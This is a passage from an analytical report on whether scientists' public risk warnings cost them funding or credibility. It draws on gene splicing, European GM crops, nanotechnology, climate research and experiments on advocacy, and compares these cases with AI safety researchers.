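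Private investors weren't scared away for long. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, the year of the guidelines and the Cambridge ban. When the company first sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in 20 minutes, and entrepreneurs founded about 80 biotechnology companies the following year. *Financing and Tax Incentives for Firms*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, lists 18 young firms that had sold shares to the public. Only three reported a profit in their latest year, and all three were losing money on their operations. Even so, by 1983 American companies and investors were spending more than $1 billion a year to commercialize the new techniques.

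The boom had other causes, including a 1980 Supreme Court decision that allowed patents on engineered organisms. The most important may have been that nobody got hurt. Cambridge's local rules don't seem to have done lasting damage. Biogen, whose co-founder Walter Gilbert had led the Harvard insulin group, opened a laboratory in the city in 1982, and Cambridge now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world.

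### Modified crops and the European freeze

In Europe the warnings about GM crops came mostly from outside the field, and much of the money left.

For years British ministers had told the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a fatal new brain disease in ten young people. The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had believed what they said, but that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake because it left people feeling betrayed.

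Later in 1996, ships from the United States began delivering soybeans that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. Traders had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so European shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained them. Monsanto and the regulators said the beans were safe. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against them, and in 1998 Prince Charles attacked GM food in a newspaper article.

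Arpad Pusztai, a researcher at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, told British television in August 1998 that rats had suffered after eating genetically modified (GM) potatoes. The institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his experiments to be badly flawed. The potatoes were not on sale, but his treatment let campaigners say that a scientist had been silenced. British supermarkets soon began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

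European governments stopped approving new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The freeze lasted until May 2004.

Company requests to run field trials collapsed, as Mitchell (2003), in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, reported.

| Year | EU requests for GM field trials |
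|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 |
| 2001 | 61 |
| 2002 (estimate) | 33 |

That is a fall of 87% in four years. Meanwhile, companies in the United States were notifying regulators of 900 to 1,100 trials a year. The two systems don't count trials in exactly the same way, but the comparison is close to the one with the second paint company in the earlier example. Many of the same firms were selling the same technology in both markets, so a global slump in agriculture or a failure of the science can't explain why trials fell so far in only one of them. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, attribute the drop mainly to the freeze.

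In a survey for the European Commission, 39% of the companies and laboratories that responded had canceled research projects on GM organisms in the previous four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech*. In the private sector, the figure was 61%. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, blamed an increasingly skeptical climate for scaring companies. Respondents gave several reasons, and about 22% named legal uncertainty as the main one, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Public fear probably did much of its damage by making it impossible to know whether a finished crop would be legal to sell.

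GM research in the EU didn't recover quickly once the rules were clearer. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) describes a steep decline in most member states even after a revised law in 2001. The European Commission (2008) counted 2,244 trial requests since 1991, and Lheureux and Menrad had counted 1,687 up to 2001. If the two counts are comparable, there were roughly 80 or 90 requests a year after that, about a third of the 1998 peak.

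Some of the money went abroad. Syngenta moved much of its crop biotechnology research from England to North Carolina in 2004. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business there too and cut about 140 jobs in Europe, saying that too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. Worldwide, farmers planted about 28 million hectares of GM crops in 1998 and 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, an organization that promotes the technology. The fear therefore did great harm to European research, but it didn't stop investment in GM crops altogether.

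### Why reassurance failed

BSE is the usual explanation for the reaction, and it is partly right. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five European countries for a 2001 report, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. Participants often brought up BSE, but few thought that GM food would cause a similar disease. They mentioned BSE as an example of how officials and companies behave when they don't know something. They also wanted to know who would take responsibility if the experts were wrong, a question that another safety test wouldn't have answered.

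But BSE can't be the whole explanation. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled puree made from modified tomatoes. It sold well for more than two years after the government's announcement about BSE, and sales collapsed only when the wider controversy intensified. Shoppers seem to have tolerated a GM product when they could choose it and it saved them money. Monsanto's soybeans had offered them neither choice nor savings. In October 1999 Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, told a Greenpeace conference that people had understandably taken the company's confidence for arrogance.

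This case is the best evidence so far for the funding argument's claim that public fear can drive away investment. Scientists have not established that eating approved GM crops has harmed anyone, so the fear also did a lot of damage over a fairly small known risk. The case is much weaker evidence for the advice to keep quiet, because companies and governments had been reassuring people all along and that didn't protect the industry. Clear labels might have helped, judging by the tomato puree, but no European government was open about the unknowns early enough to show whether that would have saved the research.

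### Nanotechnology and the fear of gray goo

American nanotechnology researchers had Europe's experience with GM food in mind when they sought funding. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told a House committee in April 2003 that public reaction to nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with GM food, and that early research on the risks could prevent this.

K. Eric Drexler had already described a much more dramatic danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by placing molecules precisely. They might cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. But assemblers that could copy themselves from ordinary materials might escape and consume all living things, a possibility Drexler called "gray goo". He wanted the work to go ahead, with preparation for the dangers, and co-founded the Foresight Institute to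 encourage both.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce dangerous things that copy themselves, and that people should give up the most dangerous research. Three months earlier, President Bill Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a program to coordinate federal research.

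Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was among the initiative's most prominent supporters and thought that assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued the point in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley objected that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to fit in the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that living cells already build complicated molecules without them, and argued that a machine could bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley answered that the enzymes that cells use work in water and couldn't build most of what Drexler wanted.

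At the end of the exchange, Smalley accused Drexler of having "scared our children". He had recently read essays by schoolchildren, many of whom were worried about self-replicating robots. The accusation doesn't bear on whether the chemistry works, but it suggests that he was also worried about how the idea would affect public opinion.

Drexler argued in a 2004 article, "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding", that leaders of the field had tried to exclude his ideas partly because they feared that public concern would interfere with research funding. Seth Baum has compared this with AI researchers who play down machines much smarter than humans. But Drexler had a stake in the dispute, and a chemist who believed that assemblers were impossible would have opposed spending money on them anyway.

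The budget for nanotechnology grew throughout the argument over its risks. The figures below come from the initiative's yearly budget reports and are rounded to the nearest million dollars. The initiative began reporting health and safety research separately in 2005.

| Fiscal year | Total NNI ($ million) | Health and safety ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | | |
| 2002 | 697 | | |
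| 2003 | 863 | | |
| 2004 | 989 | | |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 38 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 48 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 1,554 | 68 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 1,702 | 75 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 92 | 4.8% |

The 2009 figures exclude about $500 million in one-time economic stimulus funding. The total dropped to about $1.5 billion in 2015, long after the controversy over gray goo had subsided.

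Agencies decide for themselves which projects count as nanotechnology, so some of the early growth may be existing work that was relabeled. The health and safety figures are also a little too high. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects reported for 2006 were not mainly about health and safety risks.

Warnings about nanotechnology coincided with rising budgets for both the field and research on its hazards. Most of that safety research dealt with ordinary worries, such as whether tiny particles damage the lungs, and very little dealt with machines that copy themselves.

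Drexler's own program did badly. In November 2003 Congress passed a law that authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, and President George W. Bush signed it the next month. An earlier version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for building with assemblers, but the final law changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", a much less controversial branch of chemistry. In the resulting review, published in 2006, the National Research Council said that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's systems might achieve and recommended experiments to find out. The NNI never set up a substantial program for those experiments.

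His supporters found small sums elsewhere. The Foresight Institute started a technical roadmap in 2005 with a $250,000 grant from a private foundation. In 2008, when the NNI's budget was $1.55 billion, a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom.

Drexler had retreated from his most famous warning by then. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and he said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

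### Who warned, and who lost money

| Technology | Main source of the warnings | Known harm from the technology | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, US | The researchers doing it | None | NIH awards tripled from 1978 to 1982, and private investment boomed |
| GM crops, Europe | Campaign groups, with a few scientists | None established | Trial requests fell 87% from 1998 to 2002 |
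| Nanotechnology, US | Drexler and Joy | None from assemblers, which didn't exist | NNI budget quadrupled from 2001 to 2010, with almost nothing for assemblers |

None of the three technologies had caused a disaster, so accidents can't explain their different outcomes, as they partly do for nuclear power. Three cases are too few to show that a field is protected when its own researchers raise the risks, and another explanation fits just as well. European shoppers could easily refuse GM food, and supermarkets had good reason to follow them. NIH and the NNI got their money from a Congress that wanted new medicines and industries, and most voters had no product to boycott.

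The biologists also had an advantage over Drexler because they came to Congress with specific precautions and an agency willing to enforce them. Within a few years they had enough experience to relax the rules. Drexler was warning about machines that nobody knew how to build, so no experiment could show that the danger was smaller than people feared. His colleagues could protect their budgets more easily by saying that he was wrong about the whole technology, and he lost both the argument about its risks and the funding to pursue its benefits.

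## Climate change from 1977: who gained and who lost money after the warnings

Drexler's warnings threatened the budgets of colleagues who wanted to build nanotechnology. Climate scientists, by contrast, study the damage done by products that other people sell. Some critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger to win grants, which is the opposite of the argument that warnings harm funding. This section therefore considers the scientists' money and the oil companies' money separately.

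### Hansen's testimony and the research budget

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, learned early that a warning could cost him funding. In 1981 he and six colleagues predicted in *Science* that carbon dioxide would noticeably warm the planet by the end of the century. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page. In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007), Hansen wrote that the Department of Energy then reversed a decision to fund his group. On June 23, 1988, during a heat wave, he told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation.

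Excluding money that NASA moved into the program, the federal budget for research on global change grew by about a quarter from 1989 to 1990. The total rose fivefold, to $664 million, but Pennisi, in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research*, attributed this mostly to a broader definition of the program, since NASA had moved almost $500 million into it.

In November 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which required a national research plan, a yearly account of each agency's spending and, at least every four years, an assessment of the effects of climate change on the country. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and come from *Climate Change* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). "Technology" means work on reducing emissions, such as solar power, nuclear power and energy efficiency.

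| Fiscal year | Climate science | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,306 | 845 |
| 1995 | 1,760 | 1,283 |
| 2000 | 1,687 | 1,793 |
| 2004 | 1,976 | 2,868 |
| 2008 | 1,832 | 4,196 |
| 2012 | 2,506 | 6,121 |
| 2016 | 2,584 | 7,539 |

US funding for climate science grew quickly at first, roughly doubling between 1990 and 1993, and much of that money paid for NASA satellites. Between 1995 and 2008 funding rose by 4% while prices rose by about 30%, so it fell by around a fifth in real terms. It fell even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, became steadily more confident in those years that people were causing the warming.

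People who develop cleaner energy did much better than climate scientists. Technology funding grew nearly sixfold from 1993 to 2016, while science funding rose by about 30%, both adjusted for inflation in the way GAO adjusted total climate spending.

Both increases are less certain than they look. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) describes how the White House budget office added programs to the technology category and widened definitions without explaining whether the work was new. The Defense Department, for example, first appeared in 2003, with $83 million. GAO later examined 533 programs at six agencies and found only 18 whose main purpose was to address climate change. Those 18 received about 6% of the climate money the agencies reported for 2017. The rest also had other goals, and Congress might have funded many of them even if nobody had worried about the climate.

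According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*, agencies still decide for themselves which work to count toward the program. By their count, the program's funding reached about $4 billion in fiscal 2023.

### The charge that scientists exaggerate for grants

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article in April 2006 that science gets funded only if its subject is alarming. As evidence of the success of "climate alarmism", he cited the growth of federal research spending from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion. He also claimed that scientists who dissented had lost their grants.

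Lindzen's $1.7 billion was correct, but the government was already spending that much in 1995, and his starting figure predated NASA's relabeling. Funding did grow rapidly in the early 1990s, which may well be partly due to Hansen, but it didn't increase over the following decade, even though scientists kept warning about climate change.

Critics of climate spending also often cite the total, which the government reported as over $154 billion from 1993 to 2017, including the amount proposed for the last year. GAO's yearly figures for science add up to about $49 billion, just under a third of that total. NASA programs accounted for 84% of the increase in science funding after 2010, and spending on satellites does little to reward a scientist for publishing a frightening paper.

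However, these totals can't settle whether scientists exaggerated for money. Funding might have fallen if scientists had sounded less worried, in which case the warnings protected the budget without increasing it. Officials could also have favored the most alarming grant proposals even if the total budget stayed flat. The forecasts are a better test, because scientists who exaggerated for money should have predicted too much warming, and scientists whose employer stood to lose from climate policy should have predicted less.

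### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon employed such scientists. In July 1977 James Black, a senior company scientist, briefed Exxon's top managers on the greenhouse effect. His slides included an outside researcher's graph of a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in the previous 150,000 years. Two years later Exxon fitted a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. InsideClimate News, which uncovered many of the company's documents in 2015, reported that Exxon ended the tanker project in 1982 as a glut of oil cut into its earnings. Its scientists kept working on climate models, which cost much less, and publishing papers with university colleagues.

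Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of this work in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 journal articles and found 16 temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 12 of them. Company scientists had produced 12 of the forecasts with models they built or ran, mostly with academic partners, and had copied the other four from outside research. Supran and his colleagues digitized the old graphs and compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019.

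They made the comparison both by warming per decade and by warming relative to the change in the gases and other factors that drive it. With the second method, a model wouldn't fail just because its users had guessed future emissions wrongly. A forecast passed if it differed from the real temperatures by no more than the margin of error.

| Measure | All 16 forecasts | Counting each graph or table once |
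|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 passed (63%) | 10 of 12 passed (83%) |
| Warming relative to its causes | 12 passed (75%) | 9 of 12 passed (75%) |

This test is easier to pass if a forecaster gives a wide range of uncertainty. On the first measure, the two graphs that failed were among the only three without error bars. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of predicting no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%. If the world warms by 0.18°C per decade and the forecast was 0.24°C, the error is a third of the error from predicting no warming, so the score is 67%.

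Exxon's forecasts had an average accuracy score of 67%. The company's own models did slightly better, at 72% to 75%, and 18 academic and government forecasts averaged 69%. The three scenarios in Hansen's well-known 1988 warning scored between 38% and 66% on warming per decade, all below the Exxon average. Exxon's least accurate forecast was its earliest, which came from outside research and predicted far too much warming.

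The average forecasts are the best available answer to Lindzen. Academic and government scientists predicted 0.19°C of warming per decade on average, and Exxon's scientists predicted 0.20°C. The two groups weren't fully independent, since they shared methods and sometimes wrote papers together, and two of the 18 outside forecasts are also in Exxon's set. But the temperature measurements were independent of both groups, and most of the forecasts matched them. However, this test covers only temperature, so a scientist could pass it and still exaggerate how many people the warming would hurt.

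Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to get investors to sell their shares in those companies, and their grants included money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Their conclusions about the company's motives deserve more caution than their arithmetic, which anyone can check against public documents.

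### Exxon's public position

In 1988 an Exxon memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, as tobacco companies had done with their own product from 1954. But the uncertainty in the forecasts by Exxon's scientists averaged 21% either way, not much more than the 16% for academics, and none of the forecasts suggested that human-caused warming wouldn't happen.

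Exxon's scientists had also estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation, and their central estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, still wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to distinguish the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 forecast implied that the higher concentration would cause 1.3°C more warming.

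ExxonMobil's silence toward its investors is the most relevant to the funding argument. Five of the company's studies between 1982 and 2005 estimated how much more carbon people could burn while keeping warming to about 2°C, and the results were in line with modern estimates. Staying within that limit would leave some oil and gas in the ground, where it would earn nothing. Supran and colleagues found no sign that ExxonMobil told its shareholders this.

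ExxonMobil denies deceiving anyone, and it has a fair point about its research, because five of the twelve documents with forecasts were published as peer-reviewed papers. But the company contradicted that research in press releases, interviews and newspaper advertisements. The courts haven't punished it much so far. In December 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors about how it planned for the cost of future climate rules, a narrower accusation than lying about the science. Dozens of cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, but they have won nothing comparable to the tobacco settlement.

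### The Global Climate Coalition

Oil, coal, car and electricity companies set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. Its members included Exxon, Shell and Ford. In 1995 its technical advisers wrote in a draft guide for members that the basic greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied. They also wrote that the best-known skeptics' arguments were unconvincing, but the coalition cut that passage from the version it distributed. *The New York Times* reported this in 2009, along with the coalition's 1997 budget of only $1.68 million.

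In 1997 governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. American industry groups, including the coalition, spent about $13 million on advertisements against it. The campaign cost less than one day of Exxon's profit, which was around $8.5 billion that year.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. According to briefing notes for a State Department official who met the coalition in 2001, President George W. Bush had rejected the treaty partly because of the coalition's input. But the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Senators from industrial states had plenty of reasons to vote that way without an advertising campaign, so the coalition probably contributed less to the result than its supporters and opponents believed.

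Several members of the coalition decided that denying climate change was a liability. BP left in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and the coalition closed in 2002. Unlike the tobacco companies, which stuck together for decades, these firms dealt with European customers and governments that took the warnings seriously.

### Where the investment went

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries on energy, expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026. About $1.2 trillion of that will go to oil, gas and coal, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). The other $2.2 trillion is often called clean energy investment, though the term is broad.

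| Type of investment, 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 |
| of which solar | 365 |
| Electricity grids | almost 550 |
| Nuclear power | over 80 |
| Oil | under 500 |
| Natural gas | 330 |
| Coal | 180 |

Renewable power alone gets a little over half as much investment as fossil fuels, but electricity as a whole now gets more. In the mid-2010s, companies spent 30% more on supplying fossil fuels than on generating, storing and delivering electricity. By 2025 they were spending about 50% more on electricity, according to the IEA (2025).

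Falling prices helped cause this, but the warnings probably helped bring those prices down. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 90% between 2010 and 2023. At that price, an investor doesn't need to care about the climate. Solar power got cheap because manufacturers made so many panels. Each doubling of the total number ever made has cut the price by roughly 20%, so ten doublings leave it at about 11% of where it began. Manufacturers needed buyers for the early, expensive panels, and for years these were mainly people in Germany and a few other countries whose governments guaranteed them a high price for the power.

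Those governments acted partly because of climate warnings, but they had other motives, including opposition to nuclear power in Germany and, later, China's wish to dominate a new export industry. Just as warnings about smoking deserve some of the credit for cigarette taxes, climate warnings therefore deserve some of the credit for the low prices, though nobody can reliably say how much.

Climate seems to matter less to investors now than when solar power was expensive. The IEA attributes the latest plans mainly to energy security, after fighting in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers 260 billion in 2025* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that the five largest fuel-importing regions avoided about $260 billion of fossil fuel imports that year through clean energy, electrification and efficiency. The IEA's *The financial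 choices shaping our energy futures* (2026) reports that public subsidies for renewables declined in 2025 while lending to energy projects grew by 10%, much of it for clean power, grids and batteries. This suggests that the market no longer depends on subsidies.

Investment in coal is also rising because of the same worry about security and will be the highest since 2012. Gas investment will be the highest in a decade. Oil investment is falling for the third year in a row, but the IEA attributes this to long lead times, a shortage of rigs and doubt about how long high prices will last, and doesn't mention concern about the climate.

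The fossil fuel industry has lost a good deal of its share of new investment but has not become poor. ExxonMobil made a record profit of about $56 billion in 2022, 45 years after Black's briefing. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Without a cheap alternative to buy, investors moved very little capital in response to the warnings for at least the first 15 years.

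### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence that climate warnings can lead to scientists losing funding comes from 2025. On April 28, the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 authors preparing the next National Climate Assessment, a report Congress has required since 1990. It had already canceled the contract for the staff who coordinated the work. At the end of June, the government's website for the earlier assessments went offline. NASA also gave up the New York offices of the institute that Hansen had run.

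In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. The center employs about 800 people and runs computer models and research aircraft that scientists across the country use. Vought called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". Colorado politicians suspected another motive, because President Trump was then in a dispute with the state over a jailed election official. Both motives could have played a part, but Vought's stated reason is what the argument that talking about risk harms funding predicts.

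None of this needed a vote in Congress, but the budget did, and Congress mostly rejected the administration's request. The table compares, in billions of dollars, the request for fiscal 2026 with the spending law that Trump signed on January 23, 2026.

| | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 |
| NASA science, total | 7.33 | 3.91 | 7.25 |
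| NASA Earth science (part of the total) | 2.20 | 1.04 | 2.15 |

The administration also wanted to close the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's research office, which runs many of the government's climate and weather laboratories, but Congress kept it.

The proposed cuts to climate work were far deeper than those to research in general. The request for research and development across the whole government was 6% below the 2025 estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The White House may have been punishing climate scientists for their warnings, but that probably explains the attacks on the assessment and the Boulder center better than it explains the budget request. The White House also asked to cut NASA's astrophysics program by about two-thirds, and astronomers had issued no such warnings.

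Congress's refusal limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The spending law doesn't reinstate the 400 dismissed authors, and in January 2026 the NSF was still asking for ideas on restructuring the Boulder center. The 1990 law is also still in force, so the government must produce an assessment by late 2027.

It is hard to see how climate scientists would have kept more money by staying quiet. Congress pays for the assessment to learn about the danger, so an assessment that left the danger out would have no purpose. The administration's opponents in Congress, along with many Republicans, protected most of the budget, much as the American Cancer Society once protected Stanton Glantz. The cuts came 37 years after Hansen's testimony, and the field received tens of billions of dollars in the meantime, so it has not done badly out of speaking up, even if the next few years are much worse.

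### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI researchers can take little comfort from the climate precedent, because climate scientists, like the doctors who warned about smoking, didn't depend on sales of the product they were warning about. Hansen's warning to the Senate threatened Exxon's income but strengthened the case for funding his own field, so climate research budgets could grow even if Exxon's shrank.

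Exxon's climate modelers are the closest match to safety researchers at AI companies. Both groups use their employer's money to study the harm its product might do. The Exxon scientists did accurate work and published some of it, but they had no control over what the chief executive said in public. The company could shrink their program whenever oil prices fell. Several AI companies now talk about the danger far more openly than Exxon did, but their researchers still depend on their employer's goodwill.

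Government scientists who test AI systems are more like the staff of the Boulder center. Their funding doesn't depend on AI sales, and warnings give legislators a reason to provide it. But an official who dislikes their findings can easily fire them without affecting the industry.

Fossil fuels also had cleaner substitutes, which AI may lack. Buyers who stopped wanting coal still wanted electricity, so warnings about coal could eventually lead them to buy solar panels. Engineers who built cleaner technology gained more federal money than the scientists who had raised the alarm. The equivalent for AI would be a safer kind of system that does the same work at a similar price. Warnings could move money toward such a system if one exists. Otherwise, investors who take the warnings seriously can only spend less or carry on as before, and fossil fuel investors mostly carried on until they had something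 else to buy.

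## Does warning the public cost scientists their credibility?

Some researchers fear more for their reputation than their budget, and the effect on reputation is easier to test. Researchers can show a warning to a randomly chosen half of a group, show the other half something milder, and compare what each half thinks of the scientist. The second half indicates how people would have judged the scientist without the warning, which the historical cases can't show.

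Most of these experiments are about climate change, and many included only American participants. Some also measure whether people believe a warning, but someone can doubt a forecast and still respect the forecaster.

### Frightening messages and disbelief

Feinberg and Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon* (2011) that dire messages about global warming can make people believe in it less. Many people want to think that the world is fair. If children are going to suffer for something they didn't do, the world isn't fair, and the easiest way to keep believing that it is fair is to doubt the warming.

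Their first experiment used 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the students rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with the same climate facts. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic version became more skeptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

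In the second experiment described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that either supported or undermined the idea that justice prevails. They then watched frightening videos about warming. Those whose sentences had supported the idea were more skeptical afterward.

The 2011 studies had 142 participants in total, which is very few for an effect that depends on both the message and the reader's personality. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), the original researchers and two colleagues called those studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. The paper was a plan without results, so it didn't confirm the finding. It also described the finding more narrowly. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message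 increased skepticism if it offered no solution and reduced skepticism if it did.

By contrast, a 2018 experiment by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made people see more risk and feel readier to campaign. They set out to replicate that experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. The idea that fear generally backfires is therefore poorly supported. The narrower idea, that people reject a danger nobody can do anything about, is more plausible but still rests mainly on the small 2011 experiments.

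### The emails leaked in 2009

In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics said the emails showed researchers manipulating data. Official inquiries later found no fraud, but one criticized the scientists for not being open enough about their data.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, reported that 74% of Americans trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming in a national survey from December 2009 and January 2010, down from 83% in 2008. Trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source. Leiserowitz and his colleagues considered other explanations for the decline in public belief in global warming,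 including the weak economy, a new president and an unusual winter.

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher at Stanford University, thought the damage was much smaller. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*, he said that the scientific community was "overreacting" and that a sharp fall in public regard was very unlikely. But his last survey was from 2009, so he was relying on his experience of how slowly American opinion moves.

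The leak also affected some TV weather forecasters. In *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson found that forecasters who had followed the story rated their trust in climate scientists at 2.8 on average, against 3.2 for those who hadn't. Forecasters who already distrusted climate scientists may have been more interested in the story, so the gap probably overstates the story's effect.

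The scientists had been warning about the climate for decades, and trust fell when they seemed to be hiding something, so none of this shows that warnings reduce trust. The closest parallel is the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to withhold its accident estimates.

### A fictitious scientist gives his opinion

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known test of credibility. In 2014 they asked 1,235 American adults to read a short biography of a "Dr. Dave Wilson" and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* says the biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station.

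There were six versions of the post. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others, Dr. Wilson discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying what kind, or argued for limiting emissions from coal plants. None of these noticeably changed his credibility or that of scientists in general, according to a co-author's account in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the loss was small.

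So people objected to a particular policy, one that promoted a technology many of them feared. Conservatives found Dr. Wilson less credible than other people did whichever post they read, which suggests that he had already lost their trust because of the subject.

The result is reassuring, but the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 206 people, and a comparison between two groups that size would miss a real fall of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary.) A Facebook post is also much milder than a protest or a television appearance. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned scientists not to take it as "a green light" to say anything they like.

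Members of the same group then tested a wider range of subjects in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers. Another added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing in restaurants, and a third added a contentious one, such as a law requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot. Readers rated his expertise, honesty, concern for society and similar qualities from 1 to 8. The average was 5.77, with a standard deviation of 1.42.

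The table shows how much each proposal changed his rating compared with describing the dangers alone. The numbers come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which replaced several figures after the team found errors in its data.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Contentious proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
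| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

*Unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

Only advocating compulsory flu shots clearly lowered the scientist's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers of that version were less likely to think he wanted to inform the public and more likely to think he was expressing his political views. Trying to persuade people did not in itself lower his credibility, and on flu and climate change, readers who thought he wanted to persuade them rated him slightly higher.

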